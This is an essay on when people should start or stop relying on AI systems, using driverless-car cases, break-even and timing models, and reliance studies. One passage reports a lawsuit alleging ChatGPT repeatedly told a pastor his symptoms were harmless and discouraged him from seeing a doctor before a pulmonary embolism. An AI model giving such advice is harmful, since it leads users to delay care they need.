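# Trusting AI too early and distrusting it too long: what each error costs

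## What it means to trust an AI system too early or too late

People can trust an AI system too early, by relying on it before it does a job better than the alternative, or too late, by continuing to refuse it after it has become the better choice. Both errors are easiest to make while a system is still improving, because a judgment that was right when someone made it can be wrong a year later. Engineers and psychologists first described the problem in cockpits, on ships and in factories, and it now arises with cars, medical software and chatbots.

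On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it at all times. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, as the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026). The award was under appeal in July 2026.

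New York City seems to have the opposite problem. Waymo, which Google owns, runs Level 4 cars, which drive themselves without human supervision within set conditions. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten other US cities. In September, no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in New York State, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026). Yet the corrected version of a study from the city's Hunter College found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hail cars, and 87% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Waymo's crash data come from other cities, so the comparison is an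 extrapolation, and a Waymo spokesman has said that the company cannot be certain how large the benefit in New York would be.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a belief about a system, while reliance is acting on what the system says or does. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that writers on AI still draw on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. What people do often does not match how much they trust a system. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or have little trust in it but no choice about using it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that researchers cannot tell from people's stated trust whether they use the advice well. Harm comes from reliance,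 as when McGee took his eyes off the road while using Autopilot.

The standard names for the two errors, misuse and disuse of automation, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a machine or to let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could help. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. When designers set a warning without considering how rare the danger is, the alarm goes off too often for nothing, and operators start to ignore it. Lee and See give examples of both errors. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

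Lee and See's remedy is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and distrust falls short of it. They also describe resolution and specificity, which are important when a system is changing. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when capability changes, so a user with poor resolution will trust a system only slightly more after a large improvement. Specificity is whether trust applies to one function at one moment or to the whole system over years.

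Lee and See measure trust against the system's own capability and don't consider what the person would do without it. But whether someone should act on a system's answer depends on that alternative. A patient who knows exactly how often a chatbot is wrong about rashes has perfectly calibrated trust, yet she probably shouldn't act on its answer if she can see a dermatologist tomorrow. If the earliest appointment is months away, the chatbot may be the best help she can get.

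Relying on a system for a single decision also differs from using it habitually. Raees and Papangelis use "over-reliance" to mean accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a good diagnostic tool has over-relied in that case, but may still be right to use the tool every day. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed study single decisions, in which participants give an answer, see the advice, and may then change their minds. Few researchers have tracked how reliance develops over time, so these studies offer little evidence about whether people start or stop relying on a system at the right moment.

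### Where capability crosses the alternative

Timing is easier to think about as a graph of three lines over time. The first is the AI system's capability, which rises, though perhaps with setbacks. The second is how well the alternative does the same job, whether that is a human driver, a doctor working alone or no help at all. At some point the first line crosses the second. The third line is people's trust, which may not keep pace with capability. It can jump after an impressive demonstration, or stay low for years after an early failure.

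Premature trust means relying on an AI system before it does better than the alternative, with all costs counted. Premature distrust means rejecting a system based on early evidence and continuing to reject it after it has become the better option. Refusing to use a system before that point is correct, even if it looks timid at the time.

New York is a harder case than the crash figures suggest once all costs are counted. The researchers behind the comparison, who worked with the nonprofit Open Plans, expect robotaxis to add to traffic, partly because the cars would drive around empty for lack of parking (*How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*). Bhairavi Desai, who leads the Taxi Workers Alliance, told Nessen that driverless cars threaten the existence of the driver's job. Popa attributes the refusal to the mayor, the unions and the taxi lobby, and calls the reason political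 rather than technical. Even Sam Schwartz, the former traffic commissioner who runs the Hunter programme and is one of the city's leading sceptics, took about a dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco and felt "completely safe". He worries about ten companies flooding the streets, as Uber once did.

So the city may be weighing real drawbacks, and it would be unfair to attribute its refusal to distrust alone. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) notes that people may resist AI on principle, for example out of concern for dignity or for keeping control over their own decisions. But if Waymo's record would carry over to New York, residents are suffering avoidable injuries whatever the city's motives, and anyone who defends the refusal on other grounds has to weigh those injuries against the jobs and the traffic.

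There is also no single date on which a system begins to outperform people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would typically report to the police was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Some of that variation may come from differences among the local human drivers with whom Waymo was compared.

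Even within a single city, the line between trusting an AI system too early and too late can depend on what the system is compared with. Open Plans argues that New York should compare robotaxis with professional taxi and ride-hail drivers, who crash less than everyday drivers do. That seems right for a service that would mostly replace taxis. It is less clear how much safer the professionals are. The team's first version put them at 14 times safer than the typical driver, but the researchers later retracted that version's safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's crash data.

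The same product can also be trusted too early in one place and distrusted too long in another. Experts had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for driverless cars, but they now seem to be the hardest, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). In November 2026, California's regulators took Waymo off the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The incidents suggest that Waymo sent its cars onto freeways too soon, though without a crash rate they don't prove that the cars handle freeways worse than people do. That same month, New York was still keeping the cars off city streets, where they may well be safer than the drivers they would replace.

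The break-even reliability of an AI system, the success rate at which using it is exactly as good as not using it, depends partly on how much harm an error does. A wrong film recommendation wastes an evening, but a wrong reading of chest pain can kill. Break-even reliability also depends on verification, which means checking the output or supervising the system before harm results. A programmer who can test a chatbot's code may gain from a fairly unreliable chatbot, while a beginner who cannot test it needs a more reliable one or another way of getting the job done.

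People seldom distinguish Level 2 from Level 4 systems when they hear "self-driving". IIHS says many drivers trust Level 2 systems too much, and it finds Waymo's Level 4 cars safer than human drivers on a limited scale. Anyone who treats the two as one technology is likely to misjudge both. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacks functional specificity. A smooth robotaxi ride can make them careless with the Level 2 system in their own car, and a Level 2 crash can put them off robotaxis.

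### Who errs and who bears the harm

Sometimes the person who misjudges an AI system is the one harmed. Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* describes a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI. According to his lawsuit, ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, and he stayed at home while people around him urged him to go to hospital. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If the allegations are true, he nearly died because he relied on a system that did worse than an available alternative.

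More often, the error harms someone else. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. Passengers depend on that judgement but have no part in it. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to run it, and they note that this can lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation. Blaming only the operator would then overlook the design or management decision that contributed to the failure.

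A regulator's mistakes affect the most people. If New York is wrong to refuse robotaxis, the decision harms the passengers and pedestrians whom human drivers injure, as well as some people who never appear in crash statistics. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York told Streetsblog, where Jefferson writes, that human ride-hail drivers sometimes turn away blind riders with service dogs. If the state is wrong to admit robotaxis, the decision harms taxi drivers and whoever is in the road when a car fails.

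Bystanders have the strongest complaint about both errors. Benavides Leon had not chosen Autopilot and had no way to supervise it, and a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi has hardly more say over the state's licensing policy. Angulo and the Benavides family could sue Tesla, but it is hard to imagine a court hearing a claim from someone who says that a robotaxi would have braked in time. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia tried to bring the harm of delay into the Tesla appeal, arguing that excessive punitive damages hold back innovation that benefits society. This is a fair worry in general, but it assumes that the product does more good than harm, which is in dispute for a Level 2 system with an inattentive driver.

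### Why one kind of harm is easier to see

Harm from waiting is harder to identify than harm from a crash like McGee's, which has a known date, place and victim. If New York had admitted robotaxis in 2025 and the corrected Hunter figures had held there, some of the people whom taxis injured this year would have got home unhurt, but nobody can tell which ones. The police blame a driver who turned without looking, and nobody reading their report thinks of a licensing decision. The deaths and injuries caused by delay show up only when the actual totals are compared with an estimate of what they would have been with robotaxis.

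The benefits of a successful early launch are just as hard to see, since a passenger who arrives safely never learns that a human driver would have crashed. The public record of a working service therefore includes its failures but not the crashes it prevented.

Uneven crash reporting also makes self-driving cars look more dangerous relative to human drivers. About half of all crashes, and a third of injury crashes, go unreported when people are driving, according to IIHS. Until a rule change in 2025, companies with self-driving cars had to log even a scraped undercarriage. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 such crashes on public roads and judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Small counts make the comparison even less reliable. Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that the first version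 of the New York study gave Waymo a rate of serious crashes 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire fleet, based on three Waymo crashes nationwide. Miller (2026) describes one of the three in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* A human driver going 98 miles an hour hit cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco and killed someone in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo.

Trusting an AI system too early can cause harm that goes unnoticed, just as distrusting it too long can. A chatbot that gives millions of people slightly worse advice than a nurse would causes late diagnoses that each look like bad luck. The pastor's case is visible because he survived and sued. Waymo is the only driverless car company that volunteers the number of miles its cars drive without a human, so outsiders can't work out how often the other companies' vehicles crash. A harm is visible when people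 can trace it to the system. They can usually do that when a car runs a red light, but it is much harder when a tumour goes unnoticed, whether a hospital bought a poor tool too soon or turned down a good one for too long. In both situations, the only way to find the net harm, meaning the harm a choice caused minus the harm it prevented, is to count outcomes with the system and under the alternative, then compare them.

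## Calculating the cost of each error

Comparing outcomes with and without a system is easiest for a single decision. Suppose that a system gets a task right with probability a, and that a person working alone gets it right with probability h. An error costs L, whoever makes it, and using the system saves the person effort worth c. Relying on the system then has an expected cost of (1 − a)L, while working alone has an expected cost of (1 − h)L + c. Relying is the cheaper choice when

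a > h − c/L

The right-hand side is the system's break-even reliability. The term c/L is the amount of accuracy worth giving up to save the effort, and it shrinks as the stakes rise. Take someone who gets a task right 95% of the time and spends $5 worth of time on it:

| Cost of an error | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|
| $20 | 70% |
| $100 | 90% |
| $1,000 | 94.5% |
| $10,000 | 94.95% |

A system that is right 85% of the time is well worth using when an error costs $20. Its errors then cost an average of $3 per task, compared with $6 for a person's errors and time. When an error costs $10,000, the same system costs $1,500 per task and the person costs $505. Whether AI is accurate enough therefore depends on the task. A system that makes more errors than a person can be a sensible way to caption holiday photos but a terrible way to choose a drug dose.

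h is the success rate the person would have without the system. For someone with nobody to ask, this is the success rate of guessing or doing nothing.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. A triage program that misses heart attacks and a nurse who sends too many healthy people to hospital could have the same success rate. If the system's errors do twice as much harm as the person's, it has to make half as many to break even. If using the system saves no effort, that raises the break-even reliability from 95% to 97.5%.

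### Adding time

Now let the system improve. Suppose that a rises by g a year, and set c to zero, so that the system becomes the better choice when a equals h. At t years from that crossing, the system and the person differ by g·t. Someone who relies on the system for the last d years before the crossing starts with a gap of g·d and ends with none, so the average gap is half of g·d. With N decisions a year, the total cost is

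½ · g · d² · N · L

Someone who refuses the system for d years after the crossing loses as much as someone who trusts it d years too early, because the gap grows from zero to g·d in the first case and shrinks from g·d to zero in the second.

In an invented example, the AI's success rate rises by five percentage points a year (g = 0.05), there are a million decisions a year, and each error loses $100. Trusting the AI a year too early or a year too late then costs $2.5 million. Mistiming it by two years costs $10 million, because the second year adds $7.5 million, while mistiming it by a month costs about $17,000.

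If capability rises steadily, nobody needs to know exactly when the system overtakes the person. Around that time, the two do about equally well, so choosing the wrong one does little damage. Mistakes do more damage when they last for years, as when a hospital adopts a tool four years too soon or a regulator settles its view of a technology and doesn't look again for a decade.

The system becomes worth using sooner if it also saves staff time. In this example, a saving of $5 per decision lowers the break-even reliability by five percentage points, and the system reaches it a year earlier. A manager who looks only at accuracy, and waits until the system matches the staff, therefore waits a year too long. In that year, the system would have saved $5 million in staff time and made extra errors costing $2.5 million, so the delay has a net cost of $2.5 million.

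### Where the symmetry breaks

Real systems rarely improve along a straight line. Suppose progress stalls when the system is still two points worse than the person. People who adopted it early because they expected it to improve lose $2 million a year for as long as they keep using it. If it had stalled at two points better than the person, people who refused it would be losing the same amount.

A sudden jump in capability can make either error the more expensive one. If a new version takes the system overnight from ten points below the person to two points above, relying on it a year too early costs $10 million and refusing it for a year too long costs $2 million. If it goes from two points below to ten above, those figures swap. A jump also removes the period around the crossing when either error costs little, so even a short delay can be expensive.

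Rare disasters don't show up in an ordinary success rate. If one decision in a million ends in a disaster costing $5 million, that adds $5 to the expected cost of every decision. To make up for it, the system needs an ordinary error rate five percentage points lower than the person's, which takes another year. A trial is a poor way to find such a flaw, because even a trial of a million decisions has a 37% chance of passing without a disaster. People cause disasters too, so the calculation should include only the difference between their disaster rate and the system's.

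Relying on AI too early and refusing it too long can both cause irreversible harm, including the deaths of people killed by human drivers while a city delays robotaxis. But the choices themselves differ in how easily people can undo them. A city that refuses robotaxis this year can admit them next year, while a hospital that stops training radiologists can't quickly get them back. Keeping an option open therefore has some value in itself. Starting too soon can also lead to years of refusal if an early failure causes a backlash, which adds the harm of delay to the harm of the failure.

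The number of people affected before and after the crossing may matter most. If a company tries its system on 10,000 decisions a year before the crossing, being a year early costs $25,000. If refusing the system afterwards affects all million decisions, being a year late costs a hundred times as much. If a developer releases a chatbot to everyone on the first day, the early error may well affect more people, since those who still refuse it later could be a small minority. The RAND Corporation's model of driverless cars makes this kind of estimate with a changing number of cars and different rates of improvement.

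### What checking changes

People can also use a system and check what it produces. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who hands a task to an AI system, looks for errors in the result, and redoes the task herself if she finds one. If she catches a share φ of the system's errors, and succeeds at her own attempts with probability h, then

success = a + (1 − a) · φ · h

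In their main example, the system is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If she never checks the system, the success rate is 65%. If she catches every error, it is 91%. To match the 75% she would achieve alone, she has to make up ten percentage points. She gets a quarter of her own attempts wrong, so she fixes only 75% of the errors she catches. She therefore needs to catch 0.10 / (0.35 × 0.75) of the system's errors, or about 38%.

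That share falls as the system improves, to 22% for a system that is right 70% of the time and to zero once the system is as accurate as the worker. A worker who catches every error can use even a very poor system without losing accuracy, though she may save no time. So two people can reasonably disagree about whether the same tool is ready.

The required share is probably higher than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that checkers never reject a correct answer and that seeing a wrong answer doesn't affect their own attempt.

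Huang and colleagues also apply their model to real data from a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. They counted a reading as correct only if it matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician working alone was correct in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with AI in 39.5%. Using the formula, they infer that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. To be as accurate with AI as without it, the clinician would have had to catch about 28%.

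The AI did cut the time per case by about a third. By the break-even formula, that saving justifies the lost accuracy only if avoiding a wrong reading is worth less than the time it takes to read about six X-rays unaided. That value seems far too low for a missed tumour, but it could be about right for a harmless disagreement over one of 14 labels. The evidence is also limited. There were only 38 cases, and the clinician's accuracy with and without AI differed by just two X-rays. Huang and colleagues present the exercise to show how to fit the model to data, and it can't settle whether AI made this clinician worse.

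### Why small differences in skill can change behaviour abruptly

Huang and colleagues' main result is that when checking takes effort, a rational worker does everything by hand, delegates everything without checking, or delegates everything and checks it. She weighs her chance of success against the effort of doing the task, checking the system's answer and redoing what it got wrong. For any given amount of checking, each task she delegates changes her expected payoff by the same amount, so she should delegate every task if that amount is positive and none if it is negative.

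A tiny change in skill can move her from one of these to another. In their example, success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. If doing the task by hand costs her one unit, their formulas imply that with a checking ability of 0.35 on the model's scale, she works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. At 0.36 she delegates everything and catches about 35% of the errors. She would need to catch 38% to do as well as she did by hand, so her success rate drops to about 74% even though she has become slightly better at checking.

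The drop is much larger for someone who is bad at checking. She does the task by hand if it takes less than 1.4 units of effort. If it takes more, she delegates it without checking the result, and her success rate falls abruptly from 75% to 65%.

Her choice makes sense from her own point of view because, by the break-even formula, saving 1.4 units of effort on a task worth 14 makes up for a loss of ten percentage points in reliability. But success is worth 26 units to her employer, which gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does. The employer's break-even reliability is therefore about 73%, and the system is right only 65% of the time. By the employer's reckoning, she relies on the system too early, even though she is neither lazy nor misinformed.

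For the same reason, a better system can produce worse results. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, poor checkers whose manual effort costs between 0.7 and 1.4 units find it worthwhile to delegate without checking, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. While a system is still approaching human performance, each improvement can draw in more people who would have succeeded more often without it.

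I would expect real workplaces to change less suddenly than this model does.

When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share of work a person delegates, some workers delegate only part of it and the switch becomes smoother. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 agents who differed in ability and could see what their peers were doing. As the influence of peers who skipped checks grew, the share of tasks that agents checked fell gradually from 29% to almost nothing, which may be harder for a manager to notice than a sudden drop.

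Wrong beliefs about the system add to the problem. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers who overestimate the AI delegate more, and their results get worse in more cases. Workers who underestimate it do more of the work themselves, so they avoid some losses but also miss some gains.

### Why the number of errors is not their cost

Most experiments measure how often people over-rely or under-rely on AI by comparing their answers before and after they see its advice. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that this method has to leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice. When a doctor and the software make the same mistake, the patient is still harmed, but neither count includes the case.

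In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) used this before-and-after design in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Teams gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, then chose a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and replaced 1.7% of their correct first answers with wrong ones.

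Those percentages have different denominators. Per thousand questions, people gave up about seven correct answers by following wrong advice and missed perhaps two or three times as many by rejecting good advice. Every question was worth ten points, so the more common error also lost more points in this quiz. If acting on wrong advice did more than about three times as much harm as missing good advice, it would be the worse error overall. That is plausible for some medical decisions.

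The tournament also provided evidence about timing. On some questions the AI teammates could answer without asking anyone, and teams could mute one that kept getting things wrong. Gor and colleagues compared each muting with the best moment in hindsight. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, having trusted a bad teammate for too long. They muted too early in 18%, by an average of almost ten questions in a round of 20. Gor and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was more frequent but less severe than under-reliance. If costs grew with the square of the timing error, as in the timing formula, muting ten questions early once would cost as much as muting two questions late 25 times.

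Biswas more directly separates how often errors happen from what they cost. His simulated agents can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or check it. He measures over-reliance by how often they accept bad answers unchecked, with partly wrong answers counting half. He also measures regret, the value an agent loses by not making the best choice available.

 

On hard tasks with a poor AI system, over-reliance reached its highest level, 0.280, but regret was only 0.167. Accepting bad answers did the agents little harm because they would have done badly alone too. On hard tasks with a good AI system, over-reliance was only 0.119, yet regret reached 0.441, the highest in the simulation. Agents had come to defer to the AI almost always, and relied on themselves in under 5% of the cases where that would have been better. The exact values depend on the simulation's settings, and Biswas presents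 the simulation as a way to isolate mechanisms, not as a forecast.

Even a perfect user has some over-reliance by this measure. Suppose that an AI system is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and that accepting its answers unchecked is the best option. A user who does so scores 0.15 for over-reliance and zero for regret. A hospital that tried to reduce the over-reliance score to zero would make its doctors spend time on checks that aren't worth it.

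### Double-counted evidence and undertrust

People can also lose accuracy by badly combining their own judgement with the AI's. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) divide this loss into two parts. In their model, a worker chooses between two answers by weighting her own evidence and the AI's, then adding them together. An ideal worker gives each the right weight.

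One part of the loss comes from double-counting. If a doctor and a diagnostic program both rely on the same blood test, a doctor who treats the program's agreement as an independent second opinion counts the test twice. The other part comes from undertrust, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Kong and colleagues calculate the loss from double-counting as the accuracy a worker would still lose if she gave the AI full weight. They attribute the rest of her actual loss to undertrust.

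The two faults can offset each other. Suppose the worker already knows 90% of the AI's evidence but treats all of it as new. If she gives it full weight, the AI makes her less accurate unless it has at least 80% as much evidence as she does. If she gives it half weight, the threshold drops to 60%. Some distrust therefore protects a person who doesn't notice the overlap, and teaching her to trust a weak AI fully would make her decisions worse.

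Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's help. Among the 315 workers in their sample, accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with help, although workers gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight it deserved. The workers' evidence overlapped little with the AI's, by about 7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13% for Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b, so discounting the AI's evidence did little to prevent double-counting.

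With GPT-4o, workers reached 85.1% accuracy, below the model's 88.4% alone, because they overruled it too often. Huang and colleagues' formula can't produce this result, because in it a human check never lowers the success rate. When Kong and colleagues replaced the workers' choices with a rule that relied on each source according to its record, accuracy rose by 2.6 points. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers.

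With Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only the worker's confidence and how often the model got that question right, whereas the worker could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, so some of the apparent undertrust was good judgement.

At a million decisions a year and $100 per error, 2.6 points would be worth $2.6 million, about as much as a one-year error in the earlier timing example. These workers would have lost far more by refusing help altogether, since help raised their accuracy by 21 points. Both models are much weaker than current ones, and a multiple-choice test is very different from clinical work, so the figures are a poor guide to how much undertrust costs today. They do suggest that someone who uses a good system too cautiously still gets most of the benefit.

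### Whether over-reliance is the worse error

Many researchers and designers treat over-reliance as the more dangerous error. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) argue this in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, a study of 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan. They reason that a health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst failed to help. But acting on a wrong answer can directly harm a patient, for example through an incorrect dose.

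The study gives good reason to worry about over-reliance. The health workers read mock-up chatbot conversations, half of which contained wrong advice, and said whether they would follow it. They accepted 58.7% of the wrong answers on routine questions and 61.7% on harder ones. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.7% from the quiz tournament, because Wadhwa and colleagues didn't record what the health workers would have answered alone, and some of them might have made the same mistake without a chatbot.

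Which error does more harm depends on how good the existing care is. Suppose a health worker would get a question right by herself with probability h, and a wrong decision causes the same harm, L, whichever error led to it. Following wrong advice adds h·L of harm on average, because she would otherwise have been right with probability h. Rejecting correct advice adds (1 − h)·L, because she will still be wrong with probability 1 − h. At h = 0.9, following wrong advice is nine times as harmful per case. At h = 0.5 the two errors are equally harmful, and below that, rejecting correct advice is worse.

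The total harm also depends on how often each error happens. On routine questions, the health workers rejected 15.3% of the correct answers. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have many more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. Over-reliance would do more total harm only if the workers were right more than about 83% of the time without the chatbot. If following wrong advice did twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice, that threshold would be about 71%. These estimates are rough, since people might behave differently with a chatbot that was seldom wrong, and questions that are hard for the chatbot may also be hard for the health workers.

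Some of the interviews suggest that the existing care is limited. One health worker said her supervisor was often a few kilometres away and she rarely had a phone signal where she worked. Another stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that when guidance is late or unclear, a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, can threaten lives. A health worker who rejects a correct warning about pre-eclampsia and has nobody to call has little else to rely on.

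The two errors can also lead to the same kind of harm. In one mock-up, the chatbot wrongly advised against giving a late measles-rubella vaccination to a child who had missed it at nine months. A health worker who follows that advice leaves the child unprotected, and so does one who rejects correct advice to give the late dose.

Wadhwa and colleagues' argument is strong where health workers already know the answer, as they often do with the routine vaccination schedule, or where a wrong answer could lead someone to give a harmful dose. It is much weaker for an unfamiliar problem in a village without a doctor. The researchers measured what health workers said they would do, not what happened to patients, so the study can't show how often each situation arises.

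## Why trust runs ahead of capability or lags behind it

People usually decide when to start and stop relying on an AI system without knowing its error rate. They begin with an expectation, adjust it when they see the system succeed or fail, and apply what they learn to other tasks. When the developer updates the system, beliefs that were accurate may become wrong.

### How people form a belief about a system

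People tend to trust an AI assistant before they have any evidence about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with an adviser, and then answer again. In one of the four experiments, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. When person and adviser disagreed in their first conversation, GPT-5 changed the person's mind 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. After four pieces of correct advice, GPT-5 did so 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it, rather than building it up. That may be slightly too strong. Most of the trust was there from the start, but in an exploratory comparison that balanced true and false advice, GPT-5's rate rose from 74% to 90%.

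How an AI's past advice affects people's trust depends on whether they find out who was right. In another of the experiments, an AI assistant gave students four pieces of advice that were either all correct or all wrong. It then argued against the answer each student was surest of, which was correct. Among students who were told the right answer after every conversation, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had always been right, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

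The 67% figure shows that even well-founded trust carries a risk. These students had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when it stopped being reliable. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could, so ordinary mistakes may be less convincing.

People also carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. People who rated the assistant ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error, because a rational user would start afresh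 with an unrelated task. That is correct in their simulation, but some carry-over makes sense elsewhere, because a model that is good at one kind of work is often good at others. Carry-over misleads people when a model's abilities are uneven. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot fail at checking grammar may never ask it about a picture, even if it would answer well.

### Updating at half speed

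The same experiment compared people's learning within each task with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. After each answer, participants saw whether the assistant had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The formula treats a person's starting estimate, p, as if it came from S earlier answers. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, the new estimate should be

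(S · p + c) / (S + c + f)

Where possible, Biswas and colleagues calculated S from how much participants said a single correct or wrong answer would change their estimates. On average, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the formula required (47% to 52%, depending on the method).

Slow updating produces too little trust after an improvement and too much after a decline. Suppose that a woman gets a task right 70% of the time on her own, and uses an AI system only if she thinks it does better. Her opinion of it rests on ten earlier answers. In one case she thinks it is right 60% of the time, and an update has just raised the true figure to 90%. In the other she thinks it is right 80% of the time, and an update has lowered the true figure to 50%. Her average estimate then changes as follows:

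| Answers seen since the update | Improved system, Bayes' rule | Improved system, half speed | Worsened system, Bayes' rule | Worsened system, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 70% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| 10 | 75% | 67.5% | 65% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

With Bayes' rule, she reaches 70%, the point at which she should switch, after five answers. At half speed, she needs 20. Over those extra 15 answers, her choice is 20 percentage points less accurate, so she loses three correct answers on average, whether she is refusing a better system or using a worse one.

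Even Bayes' rule adjusts trust too slowly if it weights answers from before and after a system update equally. Someone who knows that the system has changed should discount the older answers.

The example also assumes that she keeps seeing the system's answers. Participants in the experiment saw them even when they chose to answer for themselves. In ordinary life, a person who gives up on a chatbot stops seeing its answers, so her distrust can last indefinitely. Someone who trusts it too much keeps seeing its wrong answers, but she learns from them only if she finds out they were wrong.

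*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, suggests that few people actually move their estimates half as far as Bayes' rule requires. People left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of answers. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the rule required, and they were more likely to change it when a result surprised them. People who never changed an estimate were off by almost 30 points at the end of a task, compared with 21 for the others. Because people round, an unchanged estimate can hide a small change of mind, and looking only at changed estimates picks out the larger changes. But if the pattern is real, distrust of an improved system is more likely to end suddenly, after a surprise, than to fade with each good answer.

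### Outdated impressions

There is little direct evidence that people judge a system by an older, weaker version of it. The closest test is *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025). Eighty people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with recommendations from an automated assistant. Across 300 images, the assistant's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Everyone saw the correct answer after each image and rated their trust after every ten.

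Trust barely changed in either group. People who started with a reliable assistant trusted it more throughout than people who started with one no better than a coin toss, even though by the end the first assistant had dropped to coin-toss accuracy and the second made no mistakes.

People's behavior changed more than their self-reports. Both groups got more answers right when the assistant was more reliable, so the people whose assistant improved did benefit. But their accuracy followed its reliability less closely than the other group's, which suggests they continued to rely on it less.

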